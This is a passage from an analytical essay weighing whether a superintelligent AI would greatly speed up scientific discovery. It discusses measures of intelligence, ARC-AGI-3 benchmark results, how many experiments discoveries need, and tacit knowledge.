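System C, by contrast, beats both A and B on every task. Its leads over A are 2, 2, 38, 55 and 15 points. Any weighted sum of these leads is positive as long as the weights are positive, so C ranks above A whichever positive weights someone chooses. The same reasoning applies to B. Mathematicians say that C dominates A and B, and we can call C superior without a single scale of intelligence.

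The usual definition of superintelligence describes something like System C. Premise 3 can therefore be kept in a more modest form, which is that a machine could be much better than the best scientists at the kinds of thinking that discovery requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will surpass people at virtually everything, because its architecture is so unlike a brain's. This prediction about machines doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. A machine might also transform chemistry while remaining poor at recognising emotions, since a weakness would matter only if it were in a skill that chemists can't do without.

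Dropping the scale creates a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion. The growth equations in the first section require a number that grows, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if levels of intelligence can't be ranked. Believers can substitute something narrower, such as the speed at which AI systems improve the training of their successors, although each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

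### Legg and Hutter's single scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to solve the problem of weights on principle. They imagine an agent, which can be any system that acts, exchanging signals with an environment. The agent receives observations and rewards and chooses its next action. An environment can represent almost any task. In chess, for example, the reward could come from winning. Their measure of the intelligence of an agent π is:

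Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Under this definition, an agent's intelligence is its expected success across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

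Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent reasoners favour simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. The data don't rule out 58, but an agent that preferred such formulas would do badly in most simple environments and so get a low score.

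The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does better, since it can learn a little in many environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K in general, so no computer could run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes a preliminary attempt at one.

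The formula also has a ceiling. The weights add up to at most 1, as does the reward in each environment, so Υ can't exceed 1. So the most ambitious attempt to make intelligence a single quantity implies that it can't rise without limit. The formula doesn't show how close people are to the top. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. A small gain near the ceiling can also be very valuable. A system that improves from 99% correct answers to 99.999% gains less than one percentage point, but makes only a thousandth as many mistakes.

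### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which seem to rule out general intelligence. They imply that every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

Suppose a learner sees the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. Of all sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1. A learner that continues the pattern, one that always predicts the opposite, and one that tosses a coin are therefore each right in half of them.

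The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method of learning is best regardless of what the world is like, but not that all methods do equally well in the actual world. Most possible sequences have no pattern, and science would be impossible in a world like that. If the theorems showed that machines can't learn better than people, they would also show that people can't do better than random guessing. The theorems also don't refute Legg and Hutter, whose measure of intelligence doesn't give all environments equal weight.

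Still, every agent does badly somewhere, as one of Legg and Hutter's own examples shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but on that round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

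A more serious problem for their measure is that the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a 20-bit change alters it by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can make even AIXI perform poorly, and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

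They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If the table above listed every possible task, System C could not exist. One system can be smarter than another only on a given list of tasks, so Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" has no meaning in the abstract. The forecasts concern a much shorter list, the work of scientists, engineers and other professionals.

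### Do abilities rise together?

Evidence from language models suggests that different abilities are related. If they were unrelated, a machine that dominated people across even that shorter list would need a separate breakthrough for each skill. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of about a hundred public models on standard benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fitted the results better than one.

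Both analyses compared models of very different sizes, which makes the correlation less surprising. Among children aged five to fifteen, scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would rise together because older children are better at all three. That would not show that reading and throwing depend on one faculty. Differences in computing power and training data may explain the correlation among models in the same way that age explains it among children.

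The forecasts, however, may not require intelligence to be a single quantity. When developers buy more computing power and data, many abilities improve at once, which is close to what premise 3 requires. The evidence is weaker for skills that the benchmarks left out, such as running a shop for months.

This doesn't contradict Mitchell, because a model's average performance can be predictable even when its individual mistakes are not. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on METR tasks of similar length.

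### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC benchmarks, thinks tests of skill measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. If one student reaches a given standard of chess after 50 hours and another after 5,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learns more efficiently. Deep Blue played better than either but hardly learned at all, because its programmers supplied the skill.

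Chollet's definition doesn't settle how much weight to give each task, because a system may learn games quickly and languages slowly. But critics can use it to make a specific argument against language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it predicts text well, and ordinary use leaves those numbers unchanged. If intelligence is the ability to learn, and a model stops learning when its training ends, then it may have many skills but little intelligence.

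A November 2025 essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, illustrates the charge with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned from a large collection of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. The essay assumes a generous 23 years of practice for a human professional, who would still have learned more than 2,500 times as fast. Unlike AlphaStar, top players could also study their opponent's habits and adapt between matches. The essay also says that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, which is no longer true. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

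Mike Brock makes a broader version of the argument in *Why I'm Betting Against the AGI Hype*, on the site Notes from the Circus. Brock points out that every known example of general intelligence, from insects to people, learns while it works, whereas language models separate learning from use. Simply letting the weights change during use causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old. Brock cites research in which this got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights, so scaling up aggravates the problem it is supposed to solve. One proposed remedy, a type of layer that updates itself during use, had worked only in models of about 1.3 billion weights. Brock multiplies his estimates for this and several other obstacles to get a low probability of AGI within five years. He allows that a radically different design might succeed.

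Brock also anticipates the reply that AI might be intelligent in an alien way. He calls this a dodge unless its defenders can explain how a system adapts to a truly new situation without continuous learning. That is a fair demand, and later experiments provide much of the answer.

### How a model with fixed weights learns a new game

ARC-AGI-3 seemed to support Brock when it appeared in March 2026. People could solve all of its unfamiliar games, but the best models scored 0.51%. By July, the best official score, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was still only 7.78%.

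The problem was largely in the software around the models. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense its history when that grew too long. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that has the model write its theory of a game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. With this software, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because they reran the games where Sol had scored poorly and kept the better result.

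GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a near-perfect score on games that are not public. To explain the score, ARC Prize reports that in the standard setup Astra invented a compact notation for recording objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median human who completed that level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to learn a game.

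Smaller systems can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and record in files which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

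These results refute the claim that a system with fixed weights can't learn anything new. The weights stay the same, but the notes, programs and preserved reasoning change, and so does the model's behavior. The AlphaStar comparison is also less damaging than it looks. Training a model takes vastly more experience than educating a person, but developers can train it once and then run many copies. How quickly the trained system learns the next thing matters more for a forecast about discovery.

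### What remains of the argument

It is harder to say whether learning from notes is enough for a job that lasts months. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares present models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. A model loses whatever it learned during a conversation when the conversation ends, unless something outside the model saves it. A notebook helps a person with amnesia a great deal, but an experienced colleague has usually learned many things that they never wrote down.

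Researchers have not solved catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models suffer more from it, as Brock argued. Companies work around the problem by mixing old material with new when they retrain a model, or by adding small sets of trainable weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues fairly confidently that good memory systems and long contexts can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, but it does not test this claim.

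ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter, because its games are short and have fixed rules and definite goals. It is more relevant that the best models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and poor learning on the job is one possible explanation. Brock has identified a real unsolved problem, but the ARC results make it much less likely that AI must solve that problem before it can adapt to anything new. The results also come from an unusually convenient setting, in which every move has an immediate result and a wrong guess wastes only a few moves, whereas a biologist's wrong guess may waste a year.

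## Can a mind reason its way to what others learn by experiment?

Premise 2 is about how much can be learned by reasoning from existing records. In the natural sciences, that depends on how many experiments good reasoning can replace. Under the strong form of the premise, it can replace nearly all of them, and under the weak form, only some.

### Kelly's thinkism and Anissimov's reply

In his 2008 essay on thinkism in The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagined that a machine smarter than any human would appear on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. Kelly thinks that people who expect instant breakthroughs confuse intelligence with work. One of them had written that even humans could probably solve the hard problems if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly replied that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the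 scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data.

Kelly adds that collecting new data takes time. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which somebody would first have to build. Experiments on cells take at least days, and sometimes months or years, because cells have a slow metabolism. Computer simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to check them against real cells, which is slow. Kelly accepts that a superhuman machine would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that it would produce instant discoveries in the first day or even the first year.

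The futurist Michael Anissimov answered him in *Think Twice* (2013). Anissimov agrees that science needs experiments, so he doesn't hold the strong form of premise 2, but he disagrees about how many it needs and how long they must take. He argues that a superintelligence could run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many in parallel and choose the most useful ones first. He describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. Physicists could similarly drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber, instead of weights from the Tower of Pisa, and run thousands of trials in the time that one used to take.

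This is a good answer for much of chemistry and physics, but shrinking an experiment on ageing doesn't make anything age faster. Anissimov suggests building artificial chemical networks that imitate a cell at higher speed, but Kelly's point about checking simulations applies to them too. He is more convincing when he questions how much biologists need to understand. A treatment might repair the damage of ageing without anyone knowing exactly how cells age. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, though they still had to give it to patients to learn that it did.

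Anissimov also points out that people have often had everything they needed for a discovery and failed to make it. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses some 2,700 years ago, long before anyone built a microscope. In these cases, people lacked the idea rather than the data. His wartime example is less convincing. He estimates that the Second World War made innovation three or four times faster, but governments achieved much of that by paying for more laboratories, factories and tests, which is the kind of work Kelly says thinking can't replace.

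Finally, Anissimov finds it absurd to think that a mind running ten million times faster than ours would have little effect on science. To such a mind, a six-month experiment would seem to last five million years. It could use that time to prepare very thoroughly for the result, but it would not get the result any sooner.

### How many experiments does a discovery need?

A simple example shows how both men could be right about the same problem. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations of something, and exactly one is true. Scientists can run experiments that answer yes or no without error, each taking six months.

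| Method | Experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test one hypothesis at a time | About 512 on average | About 256 years |
| Split the remaining hypotheses in half each time | 10 | 5 years |
| Run ten well-designed splitting experiments at once | 10 | 6 months |
| Test every hypothesis separately, all at once | 1,023 | 6 months |

The second method works because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. For example, if a biologist knows that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, she can put 512 of them in one dish and see whether the bacteria die. Either result rules out half the compounds.

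In the third method, the biologist numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first dish gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second dish gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the ten digits of the right compound's number. No dish depends on the result of another, so all ten can start on the same day.

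No mind, however intelligent, can tell 1,024 hypotheses apart with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, because nine answers can form only 512 different patterns. It might guess the right one at once, but it wouldn't know that the guess was right.

The example supports those who expect rapid discovery, because it shows that good reasoning can save a lot of time. Better choices alone make the search about 50 times as fast, and running the experiments in parallel makes it about 500 times as fast. Both speedups are well above the eightfold cut in experimental time required for the tenfold gain in the second section's example.

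For the sceptics, this example shows the limit on how much time intelligence can save. Once a competent statistician has designed the ten experiments, a superintelligence can't finish any sooner. Scientists have long known how to split a field of hypotheses, so people can also cut the time from 256 years to five. In the last row of the table, a laboratory with enough money can run 1,023 crude tests at once and finish on the same day as the superintelligence, whose cleverness saves money but no time.

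The limit of ten assumes that the hypotheses are equally likely, which is true only while nobody has learned anything about them. If someone could rule out seven-eighths of them by carefully reading old papers, 128 would remain, and seven experiments would be enough. This is the saving that the weak form of premise 2 implies. It is smaller than one might expect, since eliminating 896 hypotheses by reasoning saves only three good experiments. The limit also assumes yes-or-no answers, but experiments can give richer ones. Two experiments with 32 possible outcomes each could distinguish all 1,024 hypotheses, because 32 × 32 = 1,024. Some modern instruments, such as DNA sequencers, return millions of data points at a time.

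The example also favors the machine in other ways. The scientists start with a full list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and a suitable experiment exists for every way of splitting it. A dish of bacteria can hold 512 compounds, but no patient can take 512 drugs. In most research, each result also suggests new hypotheses, so each experiment has to wait for the one before it, and ten such experiments in a row take five years.

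### What noise changes

Real experiments sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that all ten answers are right is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a single error leads to the wrong hypothesis. If the scientists run each experiment five times and take the majority answer, they find the right hypothesis about 92% of the time, but they need 50 experiments.

A cleverer design needs fewer experiments, but noise still increases the number required. A perfect answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit of information, while an answer with a 10% error rate carries about 0.53 bits. Identifying one hypothesis among 1,024 takes ten bits, so doing it reliably requires at least about 19 experiments. With enough laboratories, these could still run at the same time and finish in six months. Random noise therefore adds more to the cost of parallel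 research than to its duration.

Errors that recur in every experiment are worse than random ones. If a drug works in mice but not in people, fifty mouse experiments may all give the same misleading answer. A good reasoner might suspect that the results don't apply to people, but would need a different kind of experiment to find out.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up a search. Luuk simulates an agent that picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the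 time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9.

This cap follows from the numbers that Luuk assigns to the agents, and nobody knows what β a human scientist has. Against a weaker agent with β = 0.009, the cap rises to 100. The simulated agents also test one hypothesis at a time, which rules out the largest savings in the table above. Luuk's other result depends less on such choices. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. Perfect judgement reduced the number of tests to about nine, and only faster tests could reduce the time further.

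### What a falling apple can reveal

The most famous argument that a mind can learn a great deal from very little data is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and astronomers realise that the flickers encode a picture. It contains about four million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. By the time the next picture comes, ten years later, physicists have two main theories of what they are looking at, and the new picture refutes one of them. Eventually they work out the physics of the senders' universe. The senders, who live much more slowly, have no idea that anyone could learn so much so soon.

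Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, as in the example of the compounds. But he thinks even Einstein came nowhere near that limit. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

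In 2023 a computational physicist examined this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* What a video records matters more than how many bits it contains. A 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing useful with its lens cap on. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, because a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their gravity pulls. Henry Cavendish measured this pull between objects in a laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. The apples would also appear to fall the same way if they were filmed in an accelerating spaceship.

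The physicist reads Yudkowsky as saying that the superintelligence would find relativity fairly likely, and shows convincingly that three frames couldn't justify that. A commenter defended a more modest reading, in which an unprejudiced reasoner might take both general relativity and Newton's theory seriously, because the video fits both equally well and the equations of relativity are short in the right notation. The spaceship supports this defence, since Einstein began working towards general relativity from the thought that someone in a closed, accelerating cabin couldn't distinguish the acceleration from gravity.

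So a great mind might get relativity onto its list of hypotheses with surprisingly little evidence. That would be an achievement, and the example of the compounds assumed it by starting with a complete list. But the mind would not yet know that relativity is true. Establishing that took observations, which Farmer (2026) recounts in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*. Einstein's theory explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newtonian physics suggested, and astronomers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. Physicists now have several theories of quantum gravity and no experiment to decide between them. An AI could add another, perhaps a better one, but it would face the same lack of data.

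Yudkowsky's story is closer to the weak form of premise 2 than its reputation suggests, because the physicists reason far better than the aliens but use the aliens' data and equipment. They have to change their theory substantially after the third picture. Much later, they read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the aliens did, and send their designs to alien laboratories.

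### Could Archimedes have discovered relativity?

Luuk has a historical argument against the strong form. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Leibniz or Einstein. He closely approximated π, explained the lever and nearly invented integral calculus. Yet he didn't discover the normal distribution, prove Fermat's Last Theorem or arrive at relativity, because, Luuk thinks, too much knowledge was missing. If relativity is step 1,000 in the growth of knowledge, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. He thinks Archimedes could not have reached relativity in one lifetime, however intelligent he was.

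Some of what Archimedes lacked was mathematics, including algebraic notation and calculus. The rest was observation, such as Tycho Brahe's records of the planets and the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. People invented the mathematics by thinking, so a much greater mind in ancient Syracuse might have done the same. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, so such a mind might even have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But nobody could have worked out the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment just by thinking. The argument therefore holds for relativity, which Archimedes could perhaps have imagined but could not have known to be true, and fails for Luuk's other two examples.

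It also applies less to a machine built today, which would start with everything in the scientific record. The Higgs boson is a closer comparison. Physicists predicted this particle in 1964, mostly by reasoning about theories they already had, and detected it in 2012. Their reasoning was right, and from it they knew what to look for. They still needed a collider powerful enough to produce the particle, and a superintelligence in 1964 would have needed one too.

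### Where is intelligence worth most?

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear. In 1903 Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his small models hadn't behaved like a full-sized aircraft, and his plane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which also provide quick feedback. Feedback in cancer research is slow because living bodies take years to respond. Mukunda adds that people use intelligence first where it works best, so the remaining problems are those where it is less useful.

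Luuk suggests nearly the opposite. If tests were cheap and quick, scientists could try everything and would have little need for intelligence. Choosing experiments well saves the most time when feedback is slow. Splitting the compounds in half saves about 500 experiments, which is about eight minutes if each takes a second but 250 years if each takes six months.

The two claims are compatible, because Mukunda's examples are mainly about how a reasoner learns to reason well. Fast feedback lets an AI system make millions of mistakes in training and learn from them, but nobody can train a system that way on thirty-year studies of ageing. If the judgement a system acquires in mathematics and programming carries over to fields where it has rarely learned whether its guesses were right, then fields with slow feedback have the most to gain from AI. Otherwise, Mukunda's pessimism about cancer is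 justified.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the general question in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots are little use if it has run out of planes. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he proposes to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five things that Amodei thinks will limit those returns:

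- experiments take real time;
- some problems need data that nobody has collected;
- some systems are too complex to predict well;
- people may resist changes, or may have to stay involved;
- the laws of physics set absolute limits.

Kelly would probably agree with most of this list, but Amodei expects AI to find ways around every limit except the last, though gradually and never completely. He thinks AI could make important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing data. His best evidence is that a few tools have driven much of modern biology, and that some of them arrived late because nobody had thought of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that cuts the DNA of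 invading viruses, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Mukunda uses Amodei's question about limits to challenge his forecast, noting that Amodei himself says particle physicists are short of data, not theories. This is consistent with the forecast, because Amodei expects the returns to vary between fields. But the tenfold figure is an informed guess. Its accuracy depends on how much of biology's slowness comes from missing ideas and how much from waiting for cells, animals and patients. If most of it is waiting, Amdahl's law applies. Under this rule from computer engineering, the steps that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole process can go.

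### Proteins, an enzyme system and a lung drug

AlphaFold is the best example of reasoning that replaced experiments. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) explains that biologists previously relied on laborious methods such as X-ray crystallography to determine a protein's shape, and that computer predictions had only limited success. Finding one structure could take months or years, while AlphaFold often predicts one well in minutes. In 2008 Kelly ridiculed the idea that a superintelligence could solve protein folding in a few hours. Within about twelve years, a much narrower machine could predict the shapes of most natural proteins, so Kelly underestimated how much a machine could infer from existing data.

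But the existing data were exceptional. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures from a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. Each structure came from an experiment and was recorded in a standard form. Biologists have no comparable archive of how cells age or why drugs fail, and building one would take the calendar time that Kelly describes.

More recent work measures how much good reasoning improves each guess. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic asked its Claude models to design proteins that would attach to 15 chosen targets. In one setup, the models had 48 hours and a lot of computing power. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked when a laboratory tested them, or about 27%, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. At the typical rate, researchers would test seven to ten designs for each success, and with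 Claude they tested about four. This gain is useful but much smaller than the fiftyfold saving in the compounds example. Because a laboratory can test many designs at once, needing fewer tests also saves more money than time.

The next case is closer to pure reasoning from existing records. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the discovery as a new enzyme system that the agents found with only high-level direction from scientists. As of early October 2026, nobody knew what the system does.

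Others dispute the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute matters for judging how independently AI can do research, but it matters less for premise 2, because the pattern was in the databases whoever found it first.

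Researchers in Japan noticed CRISPR's odd repeats in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequences in databases, found that some of it matched viruses, and proposed that CRISPR was an immune system. In 2007 scientists at a food company confirmed this by exposing yogurt bacteria to viruses. AI agents could now do the 2005 comparison in hours, although it would have failed in 1987 because the databases held too few viral sequences. The experiment would still be necessary. Anthropic's agents have found something equivalent to the repeats, and the history of CRISPR suggests that the company's new laboratory will need experiments to learn its function.

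Drug development is at the other extreme, with testing taking far longer than reasoning. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses generative AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Doctors at 47 centres in China will give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, without knowing which, and measure how fast each patient's lung capacity declines (*英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药*, from the Chinese financial site 金融界, 2026).

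The trial needs so many patients because lung capacity declines at different rates in different people, which makes a small benefit hard to detect. Amodei argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and the statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If AI finds better drugs, it will also make trials smaller, but it can't as easily make this one shorter, because the trial measures a year's decline. Doctors could stop sooner if some early sign reliably predicted the rest of the year, but establishing that would first require following other patients for the whole year.

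Insilico used AI to get from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, and chose the candidate in early 2021. The lead investigator of the drug's trial expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, and by then testing will have lasted about nine years. If the AI had found the drug in a day, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner.

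## How much knowledge exists only in practice, places and institutions?

A drug trial produces written results that a machine can read, but much of what people know is never written down. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it, and a farmer may know which corner of a field floods. A machine that reasons from records will lack this knowledge. If much valuable knowledge is like this, premise 2 has a problem even where experiments are quick.

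Critics often conflate two objections. One is that nobody could write such knowledge down as rules, because skilled people don't follow rules. The other is that nobody has recorded it in any form. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need rules, so only the second objection applies to it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something, such as play the piano. He argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the assumption that knowing how is just knowing the right facts.

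Ryle's best-known argument is a regress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires thinking about the relevant facts first. People can do that thinking well or badly too. A chess player, for example, can call to mind the wrong maxim for the position. To think about the facts intelligently, she would first have to think about which facts to think about, and so on forever, so she would never move a piece. Some intelligent action must therefore come from ability without prior reflection.

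The philosopher Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people use facts all the time without reflecting on them. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, but she doesn't stop to think about it. If he is right, a skill could still consist of facts that a person uses automatically.

Ryle's other argument is harder to answer. He wrote that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. Similarly, a learner may watch a swimmer, be told, correctly, that "that is a way in which you could swim too", and still drown after jumping in. Intellectualists reply that the learner knows the right fact in the wrong way, and that swimmers represent it "practically". One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out.

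Philosophers haven't settled this, but the forecasts don't depend on the answer. On either theory, a machine that had only read swimming manuals would be in the same position as the learner at the poolside. It matters more whether a machine can learn the skill some other way.

### Skill without rules

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for what people show in skilled practice but can't fully put into words. As he put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* illustrates this with cycling. Most cyclists know nothing about the theory of staying upright, which involves angular momentum and constant small steering corrections. Polanyi also thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the car could replace a driver's skill.

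Hubert Dreyfus, whose history of AI began with Plato, turned this into an argument about computers. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages between novice and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor names, and a novice chess player adds up the value of the pieces. With experience they begin to respond to things the rules didn't cover, such as the sound of the engine or a weakness around the king. An expert mostly just sees what to do. To test this, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

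The Dreyfuses concluded that experts don't simply apply the novice's rules faster, so a program built from rules that experts recite would never get beyond competence. The experiment is good evidence that Kaplan wasn't consciously calculating, though his brain may still have been following rules he was unaware of. Their practical prediction proved largely accurate in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on "expert systems" made of such rules and most of these systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover.

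Neural networks avoid this problem because they learn from examples or practice, so nobody has to state the rules behind a skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, without being told what a weakness around the king looks like. Driverless cars now carry passengers, but Polanyi was right in a way, because they, like human drivers, didn't learn to drive from the theory of the motorcar.

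The objection about rules therefore hardly applies to current AI. Neural networks even have something like tacit knowledge, since their designers can't put into words most of what their billions of numbers encode. But an AI system being trained to do a bank manager's job can't produce as many examples as it needs, the way AlphaZero could for chess.

### Hayek's "man on the spot"

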